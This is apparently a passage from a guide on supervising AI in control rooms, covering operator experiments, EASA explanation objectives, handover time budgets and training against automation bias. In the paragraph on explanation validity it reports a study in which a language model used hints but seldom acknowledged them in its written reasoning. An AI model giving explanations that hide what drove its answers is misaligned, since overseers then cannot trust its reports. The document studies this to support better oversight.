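Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, compared participants who had on-screen procedures with others who also had the AI. For the first fault, participants with the AI took an average of 107 seconds to switch the nitrogen valve to manual, compared with 276 seconds for those without it. For the second fault, the averages were 63 seconds with the AI and 267 without it. In the alarm flood, the difference was not statistically significant.

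The abstract also reports lower workload, but the overall workload score did not differ between the groups. Frustration was the only part of the score that improved significantly. The AI group tended to have a lower heart rate, but that result was borderline.

The AI group appeared to have lower situation awareness. They scored significantly lower when questioned during the task, although the groups rated their own awareness about the same on a questionnaire afterwards. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people relied too heavily on the AI, while those who worked through the full procedure came to understand the situation better.

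That may be right, but the two groups answered different questions. The researchers asked the AI group what the AI's advice was about, and asked the other participants which of two alarms they should check first and why. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AI group answered right after specific actions, while the others answered at set times. Some of the drop may therefore come from these differences in testing. The experiment gives a plant a good reason to check its own operators' awareness, but it is weak evidence of how much an AI reduces awareness.

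#### What predicted failure

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) is a later analysis of the simulator's logs. In the two simpler scenarios, participants with the AI recovered faster and had fewer alarms than those with on-screen procedures alone. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that those with the AI acknowledged more alarms. The proportion who failed did not differ significantly in any of the three scenarios.

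Alarm priorities did better on that measure. In the flood scenario, participants with coloured alarms and paper procedures failed significantly less often than those with white alarms. For the same scenario, they also rated the system's help in telling alarms apart at a median of 5, against 1 in the white-alarm group.

The researchers then built two statistical models to predict failure from the logs of 87 participants. The number of alarms and the scenario were the strongest predictors in both. The link with alarms is partly circular, because a tank that is losing pressure sets off more of them. Reaction time, which the AI had cut by more than half in the simpler scenarios, did not help to predict failure, so the faster reactions a supplier advertises do not show that operators will prevent more accidents.

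The two models gave different results for the alarm flood. One estimated the chance of success for groups 1 to 4 at 22, 52, 36 and 31 percent, which favours coloured alarms with paper procedures. The other estimated 31, 38, 43 and 45 percent, which favours the AI. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, too few to tell which model is right.

#### How people used the advice

In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (2024), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe problems that can't be seen in the average results. Several participants did not notice the AI's suggestions at first. Some tried to follow the advice and the full procedure at the same time, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. Others used it only when they realised they had too little time for the procedure. A plant could avoid the apparent conflict by having the AI highlight steps within the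 existing procedure, so that operators have one list to follow.

During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the other alarms. One participant tried to close a window on the screen and pressed the emergency shutdown button instead, because both buttons were blue.

The participants were not working operators, and no scenario centered on bad advice. The results show how AI advice can speed up a response to a known fault, but they provide little evidence about whether people would catch the AI's mistakes, which explanations are supposed to help them do.

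### EASA's objectives for explanations

EASA distinguishes the explanations engineers need to understand a model from those users need during operations. Its concept paper has ten objectives for operational explanations. These objectives apply from Level 1B upwards because EASA considers existing interface rules sufficient for Level 1A.

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Work out the need for explanation for each output that matters to a user's task |
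| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and without ambiguity |
| EXP-12 | Make them relevant, so that the user can judge whether a decision or action is appropriate |
| EXP-13 | Match the level of detail to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their trust in the system |
| EXP-14 | Let users adjust the level of detail, if the system can be customised |
| EXP-15 | Time explanations to suit the urgency, the user's needs and the effect on operations |
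| EXP-16 | Give an explanation, or more detail, when the user requests it |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that each explanation is valid |
| EXP-18 | Provide procedures for responding when monitoring shows a problem with the operating domain or the AI's confidence |
| EXP-19 | Inform the user of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them |

#### Relevance and detail

EXP-12 is demanding because an explanation can be true and still be useless for judging a decision. EASA suggests that an explanation might include the AI's goal, the factors it weighed, any trade-off it made between cost and risk, and the source of its data. The source matters, for example, when two pilots have weather information from different systems and need to know which one the AI used.

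A complete explanation would take too long to read. EASA recommends short explanations in urgent situations and fuller ones when the user has time, with more detail for novices than for experts. It also suggests that users who trust the system may accept less detail. This last suggestion is risky if designers apply it automatically, because operators who trust the system too much would get less information to check it with when they most need a reason to check. A safer design would set a minimum explanation for every request, such as the main reason and the relevant measurement, and let operators add to it.

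#### Timing

An explanation should come before any action that affects how the user runs the operation. EASA's example is an AI that can lower the landing gear, which changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, the explanation may have to come afterwards. EASA also counts what users learn in training as "latent explainability", since they can use it to interpret the AI's behaviour without an on-screen message. The column's operator might learn that the AI often trims the steam at dusk as the air cools. This knowledge saves reading time, but it goes out of date when engineers retrain the model.

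#### Validity

The concept paper gives no method for meeting EXP-17, although a false explanation can do more harm than none. Some AI systems generate their explanations as text, which may not reflect what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic inserted hints into test questions. When the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time on average.

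Engineers can test an explanation by changing the factor it names. If the column's AI attributes a steam cut to a warmer feed, they can rerun the model with a cooler feed and everything else unchanged. If the AI makes the same cut, the explanation is wrong.

#### Warnings about the operating domain

EXP-18 and EXP-19 depend on other objectives that require the system to estimate its confidence and monitor its own inputs. EASA wants the monitoring to cover both the range of each input and its distribution. If every feed sample in a week fell just inside the same limit, a range check alone would not flag them, even if the training data had very few samples near that limit.

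An "outside domain" light meets EXP-19 only if the operator knows how to respond. A better message would give the measurement, the tested range and the response, for example "Feed 38 percent light material, tested to 35. Do not approve steam cuts." It still couldn't warn operators about conditions that nobody measures.

#### How much the operator has to understand

EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. The European Cockpit Association goes further. According to Halldale, it considers "black box" systems, whose workings people cannot understand or track, unsuitable for safety-critical use.

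Taken literally, the association's rule would exclude many neural networks. Excluding them is reasonable where a pilot would have no other way to judge the output in time. In a process plant, conventional software can limit what the AI does, and independent readings show the result. An operator can therefore supervise a model safely without understanding all of it, but still needs a way to tell when a particular move is wrong.

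### When explanations help to find errors

People often find advice more convincing when it comes with reasons, even if the advice is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. They relied less on the incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

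*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) also found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, although the answers were no more accurate. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence.

Explanations can also reduce misplaced reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 731 participants, mainly using mazes. Explanations helped when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. When explanations didn't save effort, people tended to accept the answer without checking.

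Answering questions and solving mazes are very different from running a plant, and most participants had no professional expertise in the task. But the results fit Mercado's experiment, in which people had outside information to compare with the agent's reasons. An explanation is likely to improve error detection if it leads the operator to evidence that could prove the AI wrong and there is time to check it. For example, an operator with a separate feed thermometer can check the claim "Feed temperature has risen to 62°C". "94 percent confident, based on similar conditions" gives the operator nothing to check and will probably raise trust without improving error detection.

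Overall accuracy can rise even when operators catch fewer of the AI's errors. Suppose one request in ten is bad. Without explanations, operators approve 80 percent of good requests and reject 60 percent of bad ones, so they decide correctly 78 percent of the time (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60). With explanations, they approve 95 percent of good requests but reject only 45 percent of bad ones. Their overall score rises to 90 percent, even though they now miss 55 percent of the AI's errors, up from 40 percent. Anyone testing an explanation should report the two rates separately.

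### A display for the column

The column's display can combine the three methods on one page. Its main graphic is based on how a liquid's boiling point at a given pressure depends on what the liquid contains. Conventional software uses the measured pressure, and nothing from the AI, to calculate how hot the bottom of the column should be when the separation is working. If the bottom is colder than that, light material that should have boiled off has probably reached it, and the column needs more heat.

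| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Top | Who controls each setpoint; what the AI may change without approval; its current goal |
| Left | Temperatures at three heights over the past 30 minutes, with the expected bottom temperature as a line |
| Centre | Steam setpoint, measured steam flow and valve position; the room left within the 5 percent band |
| Right | The AI's request, its main reason, the temperature it predicts, and the time since the request appeared |
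| Bottom | Alarms in order of priority; operating-domain warnings; the time of the last feed analysis |

After the feed change, the AI requests a further 3 percent steam cut. The screen gives a warmer feed as the reason and shows a prediction that the bottom of the column will stay at 118°C. The operator looks to the left and sees that the bottom temperature is 117.2°C and falling, below the expected line. The feed is warmer, as stated, but the column is getting too cold, so the operator rejects the request.

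If the plant's analyser takes four minutes to process a sample, the warning that the feed is outside the operating domain may arrive after the operator has to decide. The screen shows the time of the last analysis so that operators don't mistake an old "within domain" result for a current one. The operator can still make the right decision from the temperature readings, which do not depend on the warning.

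If the two lower thermometers disagree, the display marks both as doubtful and shows the third beside them. It does not average them, since an average would hide the fault.

The switch that turns the AI off has its own shape and colour and sits apart from the buttons that open and close windows. Before settling on the layout, the designers should give operators a mix of good and bad requests and time how long they take to find the reading they need to judge each one. If operators regularly need more than about 30 seconds of the two minutes to find a reading, the designers should move it somewhere more prominent.

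## Planning the handover from AI to operator

The column's AI switches off at once, but the operator may need several more minutes to get the column under control. A handover plan has to ensure that the operator can do this in the time the process allows. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed research on autonomous ships and found that people's unsafe actions cluster in handovers and emergencies, so handovers are worth planning carefully.

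### The steps of a handover

An operator who takes over has to notice that something needs attention, understand what is happening, decide what to do, and act. Then the process has to respond. The handover is complete only when the measurements start returning to normal, which can be long after the operator first touches the controls.

People often act before they understand. An alarm can trigger a practised movement, such as grabbing a wheel or pressing a switch, almost automatically, while understanding requires looking at several things and fitting them together. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath measured the gap between acting and understanding with 60 people in a driving simulator. At Level 3 on the scale of car automation, drivers need not watch the road until the car asks them to take over. Some participants played Tetris on a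 tablet while the car drove itself at 120 km/h.

When the car signalled these distracted drivers to take over, 90 percent had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within six to seven seconds, and had switched the automation off within seven to eight. They took 12 to 15 seconds to first glance at the mirror and speedometer, which the researchers treated as a sign that they were taking in the traffic situation. At 120 km/h, a driver who switches the automation off five seconds before checking the mirror travels about 170 metres without knowing what is behind.

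A plan that counts the handover as finished when the operator presses a button therefore stops the clock too early.

### How long people take

Most of the evidence on handovers comes from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. Take-over time was measured from the request to take over, or from the event that called for a response, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. It averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

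Much of that spread reflects how much time the drivers had. In experiments that compared long and short time limits, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time, and the slowest result came from a test with a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people often respond as fast as the situation requires, which may be slower than they could. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds. Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, so tests that repeat the same event will underestimate how long people take in a real takeover.

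Average response times are a poor basis for a plan. A few people take much longer than the rest, and the averages leave out drivers who never responded. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and drivers can respond quickly but badly, for example by swerving. Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis cannot support general guidelines on how much time is safe.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and divided the time a driver needs into two parts:

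time budget = takeover time + buffer

The takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate input. The buffer covers the manoeuvre that follows and any margin for error. In the experiments compared, the recommended budgets averaged 2.65 seconds of takeover time and 6.00 seconds of buffer. Takeover time, which is what most reaction-time studies measure, was therefore less than a third of the recommended budget.

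Takeover times vary even more when nothing is urgent. EE World reports that the researchers Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in such conditions.

Outside cars, handovers often take minutes. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 ship's captains how long they need to reach the bridge and understand the situation after a junior officer calls them. The average answer was 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes otherwise, though some captains gave up to ten minutes even for emergencies. These estimates are from memory and include the walk to the bridge. In the Torino control room, students with on-screen procedures didn't have to walk, but still took more than four and a half minutes on average to switch one valve to manual.

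#### Why driving times do not transfer

A driver who looks up can see the road, but an operator has to work out the state of a column from its readings. Braking is a reasonable first response to many hazards, whereas the right response to rising pressure might be more cooling, less steam or a shutdown, depending on the cause. Acting before understanding the cause is therefore riskier for the operator. A column may also take minutes to respond, while a car begins to slow almost as soon as the driver brakes.

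The pattern probably applies to plants better than the numbers do. Managers should expect people to be slower the first time, and some to be far slower than average. They have to measure the times themselves rather than assume them as Boeing did for the 737 MAX.

### A time budget for the column

Automation can also hide a problem until much of the time available to respond has passed. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (2025), van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated light aircraft while ice slowly built up on it. The ice made the nose rise, and the autopilot held it down by moving the pilot's controls steadily forward, which no instrument showed. After 92 seconds the controls reached their forward limit, and the autopilot could no longer compensate. Eight of the 20 pilots noticed the problem only when the aircraft began to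 stall. Only six pilots named ice as a plausible cause, so noticing the problem did not always mean understanding it. The pilots did not normally fly this aircraft, and it had no trim indicator, so they might have done better in their own cockpits.

The invented column can fail in the same way. Suppose a fan in the cooling tower stops and the condenser's cooling water steadily warms. The AI raises the water flow by 1 percentage point a minute, which keeps the column's pressure normal. The approval rule for steam does not cover cooling water, so the AI can use its whole 5 percent band without approval. After five minutes it reaches the limit, the pressure starts to rise, and an alarm sounds. The column still trips 12 minutes after the fault began, so the operator has only seven minutes to respond after the alarm.

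The operator needs one minute to notice the alarm, four to diagnose the fault and choose a response, and one to cut the steam so that less vapour reaches the condenser. The pressure then takes three minutes to respond. The total is nine minutes, but the operator has only seven. The operator would regain control at minute 14, two minutes too late to prevent the trip.

An earlier warning changes the result. The drift is steady, so the AI has used 40 percent of its band by minute 2 and 60 percent by minute 3.

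| Warning | Operator notices | Finishes diagnosis | Has acted | Column responds | Margin before the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band used up (minute 5) | Minute 6 | Minute 10 | Minute 11 | Minute 14 | 2 minutes too late |
| 60% of band (minute 3) | Minute 4 | Minute 8 | Minute 9 | Minute 12 | None |
| 40% of band (minute 2) | Minute 3 | Minute 7 | Minute 8 | Minute 11 | 1 minute |

In Liang and colleagues' terms, the earliest warning gives a budget of ten minutes, with six of takeover time and four of buffer. The column takes three of the four buffer minutes to respond, which leaves only one to spare. That margin is thin, because an operator who needs seven minutes for the diagnosis instead of four would again regain control at minute 14.

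### Remedies and what they cost

#### Earlier warnings

The warning has to track how much of its cooling band the AI is using, because the pressure looks normal until the band runs out. This will produce false warnings, especially if the threshold is low. Suppose that in ordinary running the AI reaches 60 percent of the band once a week, and 40 percent twice in every 12-hour shift, mostly on warm afternoons. If a fan fails once every ten weeks, operators will get about ten false warnings for each real one at 60 percent, but 280 at 40 percent. Few operators would keep diagnosing warnings carefully when so many were false. Liang and colleagues cite the same risk in cars, where drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

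It would be better to base the warning on how fast the AI uses up its band. Conventional software could sound it when the AI has used 1 percentage point of the band per minute for two minutes. This warning would also sound at minute 2, but a slow adjustment on a warm afternoon would not set it off. The plant could keep the 60 percent warning for slower drifts, which the new warning would miss but which leave more time.

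#### Gradual transfer

The AI can hand over one function at a time, whereas the autopilot on Air France 447 handed over everything at once. In the column, the AI could keep managing the cooling water while the operator takes over the steam. This keeps the column steadier while the operator thinks, though it does not shorten the nine minutes.

The drawback of gradual transfer is that the operator and the AI both control the process for a time. When the operator cuts the steam, the pressure falls, and the AI may respond by reducing the cooling water. The operator then sees less effect than expected and may cut the steam too far. Holding the cooling water at its last setting once the operator has adjusted the steam would prevent this. Gradual transfer also does not help when the AI is the problem or has lost the sensor it depends on.

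#### A safe holding state

A *safe holding state* is a condition in which the process can wait without continuous decisions, so the operator has no deadline for taking over. The experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described this as the usual arrangement for driverless vehicles that need remote help. The vehicle first reaches a state of minimal risk, most likely a standstill, and the remote operator then takes over.

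The column could stop taking feed, lower its steam and return all its condensed liquid to the top. It makes no product in that state, and returning to normal might take an hour, so each false activation could lose an hour of production. A full trip and restart would lose more. Engineers also have to check that the state is safe for each fault, since a column with no cooling cannot stay in it for long. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, but level flight on a steady heading can sometimes give the crew time to think.

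#### A second operator

A colleague can share the work and question the diagnosis, but has to be close enough to help in time. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested this for EASA with nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. One pilot flew alone in cruise while the captain rested elsewhere. The captain was back about two minutes after being called. To allow for grogginess after sleep, though, the trial procedure did not let a returning pilot act until 15 minutes after the call, by which time the column would have tripped.

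The procedure was hard to follow. In eight of 18 runs, the pilot flying began a diversion without waiting, and in four of those the crew later corrected the choice of airport. One pilot had picked Lisbon despite a significant tailwind for landing and recognised the mistake only while briefing the captain, so the briefing was a useful check even though it caused a delay. Pilots also said they might hesitate to wake a captain for nothing, and asked for unambiguous call-back rules. When the rule was to call at the first caution alarm, all nine did so within three minutes. Because the trial had so few crews, and none of them had really slept, it can reveal problems but not how often they would occur.

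A second operator can help with the column only if they are already in the control room. Even then, if they shorten the diagnosis by one minute but take a minute to brief, the plant pays a second salary without gaining any time. Spreading one operator across several processes is worse. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, found that people supervising three simulated ships handled interventions less well than people supervising one.

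#### Keeping the operator active

An operator who already knows the state of the process can skip part of the diagnosis. In the icing experiment, pilots who kept their hands on the controls during automated flight noticed the ice an average of 23 seconds sooner than those who did not. *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* (2025) found that pilots were more alert and reacted faster when they managed the engine thrust themselves and left the rest to the autopilot.

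If a regular task kept the column's operator familiar with the cooling system, the diagnosis might take two minutes instead of four. With the warning at minute 2, that would raise the margin from one minute to three. But the operator would have less time for other units, and the plant would lose some of the AI's efficiency.

Operators who are actively in control can still miss problems, though. Two of the 20 pilots flying by hand corrected for the ice without realising it until the aircraft began to stall, and pilots detected a failing engine no sooner when flying by hand than when using autopilot. Veitch and colleagues found that monitoring passively for 30 minutes rather than five affected boredom but made only a minor difference to performance. A full shift could have a larger effect.

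### Confirming who has control

When one pilot passes the controls to another, the first says "you have control" and the second replies "I have control". Autopilots often disconnect first and sound a warning afterwards. According to AVweb's *Safety Researchers Suggest Autopilot Redesign*, Eric Geiselman and colleagues proposed reversing this order, so that the pilot has to acknowledge taking over before the autopilot disconnects. This only works while the automation can still do its job. If it has lost the data it needs, it should move to a state the designers chose beforehand and announce the change.

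The rule should also be limited to handovers that the AI initiates. An operator who decides to take over must be able to do so immediately, without waiting for the AI to approve it.

The warning for the column has two buttons. Pressing "Acknowledge" shows everyone that someone is working on the problem, and the AI stays in control. Pressing "Take control" transfers a named function, such as the cooling water, to the operator, and the label beside that function changes from "AI" to "Operator". The operator then makes a small change and checks that the measured flow responds. If a colleague is present, the operator also says aloud which functions are now manual.

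### When the operator does not respond

Operators may not respond to a handover request because they are away from the console, ill, or busy with another alarm. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, drivers of a simulated car had 30 seconds to take over. The car sounded a tone every five seconds, then continuously for the last five, and stopped if the driver had not taken over.

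A plant can follow the same sequence on a slower clock:

| Time after the fault | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 2 | The AI is using up its band quickly | Warning at the console |
| Minute 3 | Nobody has acknowledged it | Louder alarm, and a call to the shift supervisor |
| Minute 8 | Nobody has made an effective correction | Conventional software starts the holding state |
| Minute 12 | The holding state has not worked | The trip shuts the column down |

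An operator who kept to the time budget would have cut the steam at minute 8. Starting the holding state then gives the column three minutes to respond, with one minute to spare. It also allows for an operator who is slow to diagnose the problem, which an earlier warning could not do.

The step at minute 8 has to depend on the state of the column, not on which buttons the operator has pressed. Otherwise an operator who presses "acknowledge" and then gets stuck, or who takes control and makes the wrong correction, would cancel the protection. Once the column is holding, the AI cannot restart production by itself; a person has to find the cause and decide whether to restart.

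## Training operators to check the AI

A clear display and an early warning help only if the operator uses them to check the AI. In the column, approving a steam request takes one click, and nearly every request is good. The best-known review of the research concluded that telling operators during training to check anyway does not prevent overreliance, but experiments by one of the review's authors suggest that a different kind of training reduces it.

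### What the 2010 review concluded

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), brought together research on complacency and *automation bias*, which others had mostly studied separately. In automation bias, people let an automated aid's output replace their own search for information, and so make omission and commission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

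Parasuraman and Manzey explained both problems in terms of attention. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one. An operator dealing with a faulty pump will probably take attention away from the AI, because it seems to need the least, and training can't make up for a workload that leaves no time to check it.

The attention account may also explain why ordinary practice fails. Each time an operator approves a good request without checking it, nothing goes wrong, so over a month of work with a reliable AI the operator may learn not to check. But the review's conclusion was about preventing automation bias completely, and someone setting up a course also needs to know how far training can reduce it.

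### The Berlin experiments

Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied this with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The system keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature in range automatically until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and lists the repair steps. Participants can verify the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. Because participants have to click to see each item, the researchers could record exactly what they checked.

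#### Missed alarms

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom the researchers later excluded. The students spent four hours learning to find faults by hand. On another day they learned to use a diagnostic aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly for half of the students, but failed to report two of the ten for the other half. After each practice unit, the experimenter told the second group how well they had detected the faults.

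The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid reported the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80 percent did not notice the tenth fault before a reading passed the outer limit of its range, compared with 18.2 percent of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The groups were tiny, and the percentages match 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11.

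When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22.2 and 18.2 percent. The warned group had apparently learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. Operators could learn the same way on the job, but a fault in the plant would have to go undetected first.

For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a false diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students ordered the wrong repair. Practice with missed alarms made no difference to this result. Students with that practice had looked around more while the aid was silent, making about 19 clicks a minute against 14 in the other group, but they had not verified its diagnoses any better. Both groups had looked at about 60 percent of the relevant readings for the first nine faults.

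#### False diagnoses

A companion study staged the opposite failure by giving trainees false diagnoses during practice. Bahner and colleagues report that these trainees later verified diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that the aid could fail, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. People seem to treat an aid's alarms and its diagnoses as separate functions, and lose confidence only in the one that has failed. This is sensible, because an aid can be good at one and poor at the other, but it means practice with one kind of failure does not protect against another.

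The group's largest test of false diagnoses had 88 students. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave half of them a false diagnosis at the start of the session. Everyone then received 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a false one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen a false diagnosis before followed this one (20 percent), compared with two of the 44 who had (5 percent). The difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to seven people, so the true benefit of the early false diagnosis could be much smaller or larger.

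The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference. Students who had used the aid for only half an hour were already willing to follow it when it was wrong, so operators need this training before they first work with the AI.

After the early failure, students' ratings of their trust in the aid fell sharply, then recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking did not decline as trust returned: they still looked at 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 percent among students who had seen no failure. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor way to find out whether operators are checking.

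These results conflict with the review less than they seem to. Students in every group had been told to check, but many still followed false advice, as one would expect from the review. Encountering a failure reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

### Looking without seeing

In another experiment in the 2012 paper, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without it. When the aid gave its first false diagnosis, 18 of the 42 followed it, including 11 who had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. The fault was not unusually hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students without the aid got it right.

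Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the diagnosis. Those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. They still checked the readings, but apparently without taking in what the readings showed.

To test this explanation, the researchers stopped the 88-person experiment immediately after the final decision and asked the students what they had seen. Of the 11 who had followed the false diagnosis, six had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report the evidence. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the diagnosis, when it had been much too low. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not give a clear reason for following it. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account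 of the experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports that students had to pass a 45-minute test of finding faults by hand before they could take part, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The results fit that explanation, but because the memory test came after the decision, some students may have seen the low flow and then misremembered it to match the diagnosis they had accepted. With only four people, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

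A record of clicks or eye movements can show that an operator looked at a thermometer, but not that the operator noticed the temperature falling. Bainbridge had the same doubt about making operators keep a log. An instructor learns more by covering the screen and asking, "What was the bottom temperature doing, and what did that tell you about the request?"

### A rule for training

The Berlin results support having trainees rehearse each kind of AI failure separately, giving them feedback on every case, and teaching them a routine for checking the AI.

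The benefit of practising with one kind of AI error did not carry over to other kinds, so operators need to practise each kind separately. An operator who has practised rejecting bad steam requests has not learned to notice when the AI fails to make a request it should have made.

Trainees need feedback because they may not notice some failures on their own. A trainee who doesn't notice that the AI failed to raise an alarm, and is never told, will remember the exercise as another success for the AI. False diagnoses were easier to learn from in the Berlin simulator because the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair. In the column, an operator who approves a bad steam cut will see the temperature fall, but one who rejects a good cut never sees what it would have done and may conclude that the rejection was right. A simulator can show both outcomes by running the same request twice, once approved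 and once rejected.

The case for a routine is less direct. In the 2008 experiment, students who caught the false diagnosis had looked at 89 percent of the relevant readings for the earlier faults, against 49 percent for those who followed it. Careful people may simply be better at both, so this does not prove that teaching people to check more would help. And because people can look without seeing, the routine has to make them use what they look at. For a steam request, it might be:

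1. Before reading the request, look at the temperatures and decide whether the column needs more or less heat.
2. Read the request and its reason, then name one reading that would show it to be wrong.
3. Say that reading's value and direction aloud, and whether they fit the request.
4. Approve or reject. If the two minutes are nearly over and the answer is still unclear, reject, which leaves the steam where it is.
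5. Two minutes after an approval, compare the bottom temperature with the AI's prediction.

Deciding before reading the request is an example of *cognitive forcing*, a technique that makes people think about a problem before they can accept advice on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, lists it among the methods studies have tried against overreliance. The Berlin experiments did not test this routine, and operators could learn to recite it as mechanically as they click, so the plant has to measure whether operators catch more errors when they use it.

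The routine also has to be short. In the experiment with three versions of the aid, students completed 97.6 percent of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, but 91.1 percent when they also had to adjust the system and watch the response. Students whose aid would carry out the whole repair skipped these longer checks most often. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports a similar pattern among clinicians, who defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. If operators need six readings to judge a request, engineers should simplify the display before anyone blames the operators for skipping some.

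### What better checking costs

Operators who check more will catch more errors, but they will probably also reject more good advice. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong and 980 are correct. The rates below are illustrative, and all except the 26 percent are invented. That figure is the share of participants in Bahner's study who did not follow the false diagnosis. They were students and each faced only one false diagnosis, so it isn't an estimate for working operators.

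| Wrong ones caught | Correct ones rejected | Errors let through | Good recommendations lost | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0% | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| 80% | 5% | 4 | 49 | 25% |
| 80% | 1% | 4 | 10 | 62% |
| 90% | 10% | 2 | 98 | 16% |

Raising the catch rate from 26 to 80 percent stops about 11 more errors. If operators also begin to reject 5 percent of the correct recommendations, the plant loses 49 of them. The change is worthwhile if an error does more than about four and a half times as much harm as a lost recommendation (49 ÷ 10.8). For the column it probably does, since rejecting a good steam cut wastes some steam, while approving a bad one can lead to a trip and hours of lost production. The balance could be different for an air traffic controller, because rejecting a good instruction to separate two aircraft may be as dangerous as accepting a bad one.

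The last row uses the standard suggested for the column's operator, who had to reject 90 percent of bad requests and approve 90 percent of good ones. That standard looks balanced in a test where half of the requests are bad, but in a plant where only 2 percent are bad, the operator would reject 98 good requests for every 18 bad ones. Once the plant knows how often its AI is wrong, it should therefore require operators to approve a higher share of good requests, perhaps 98 or 99 percent.

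Operators get little practice at catching errors in ordinary work. At six requests per 12-hour shift, 1,000 requests take about 83 days. If 20 of those are bad and four crews share them equally, each crew sees five bad requests in that time, or about one every 17 days. A crew that approves three of the five without noticing the errors has even less to learn from.

### Judging how reliable the AI is

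To calibrate their reliance on an AI, operators need some idea of how often it is wrong and in what way. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) treats this as two abilities, sensitivity and calibration. Someone who rates a 90 percent reliable aid at 70 percent and an 80 percent reliable aid at 60 percent is sensitive to the difference but poorly calibrated, because both estimates are 20 points too low. Operators need sensitivity to notice when the AI gets worse, and calibration to know how much checking it needs.

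People are slow to notice a gradual decline in an automated aid's reliability. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, a 2026 analysis of an experiment with 60 people, examined how much reliability an aid had to lose before participants had a 50 percent chance of reporting a failure. The aid started at 75 or 90 percent reliability and gave no sign of the change. The loss had to be larger when participants had seen fewer cases. In the later part of the experiment, it also had to be larger if the aid had started at 90 percent.

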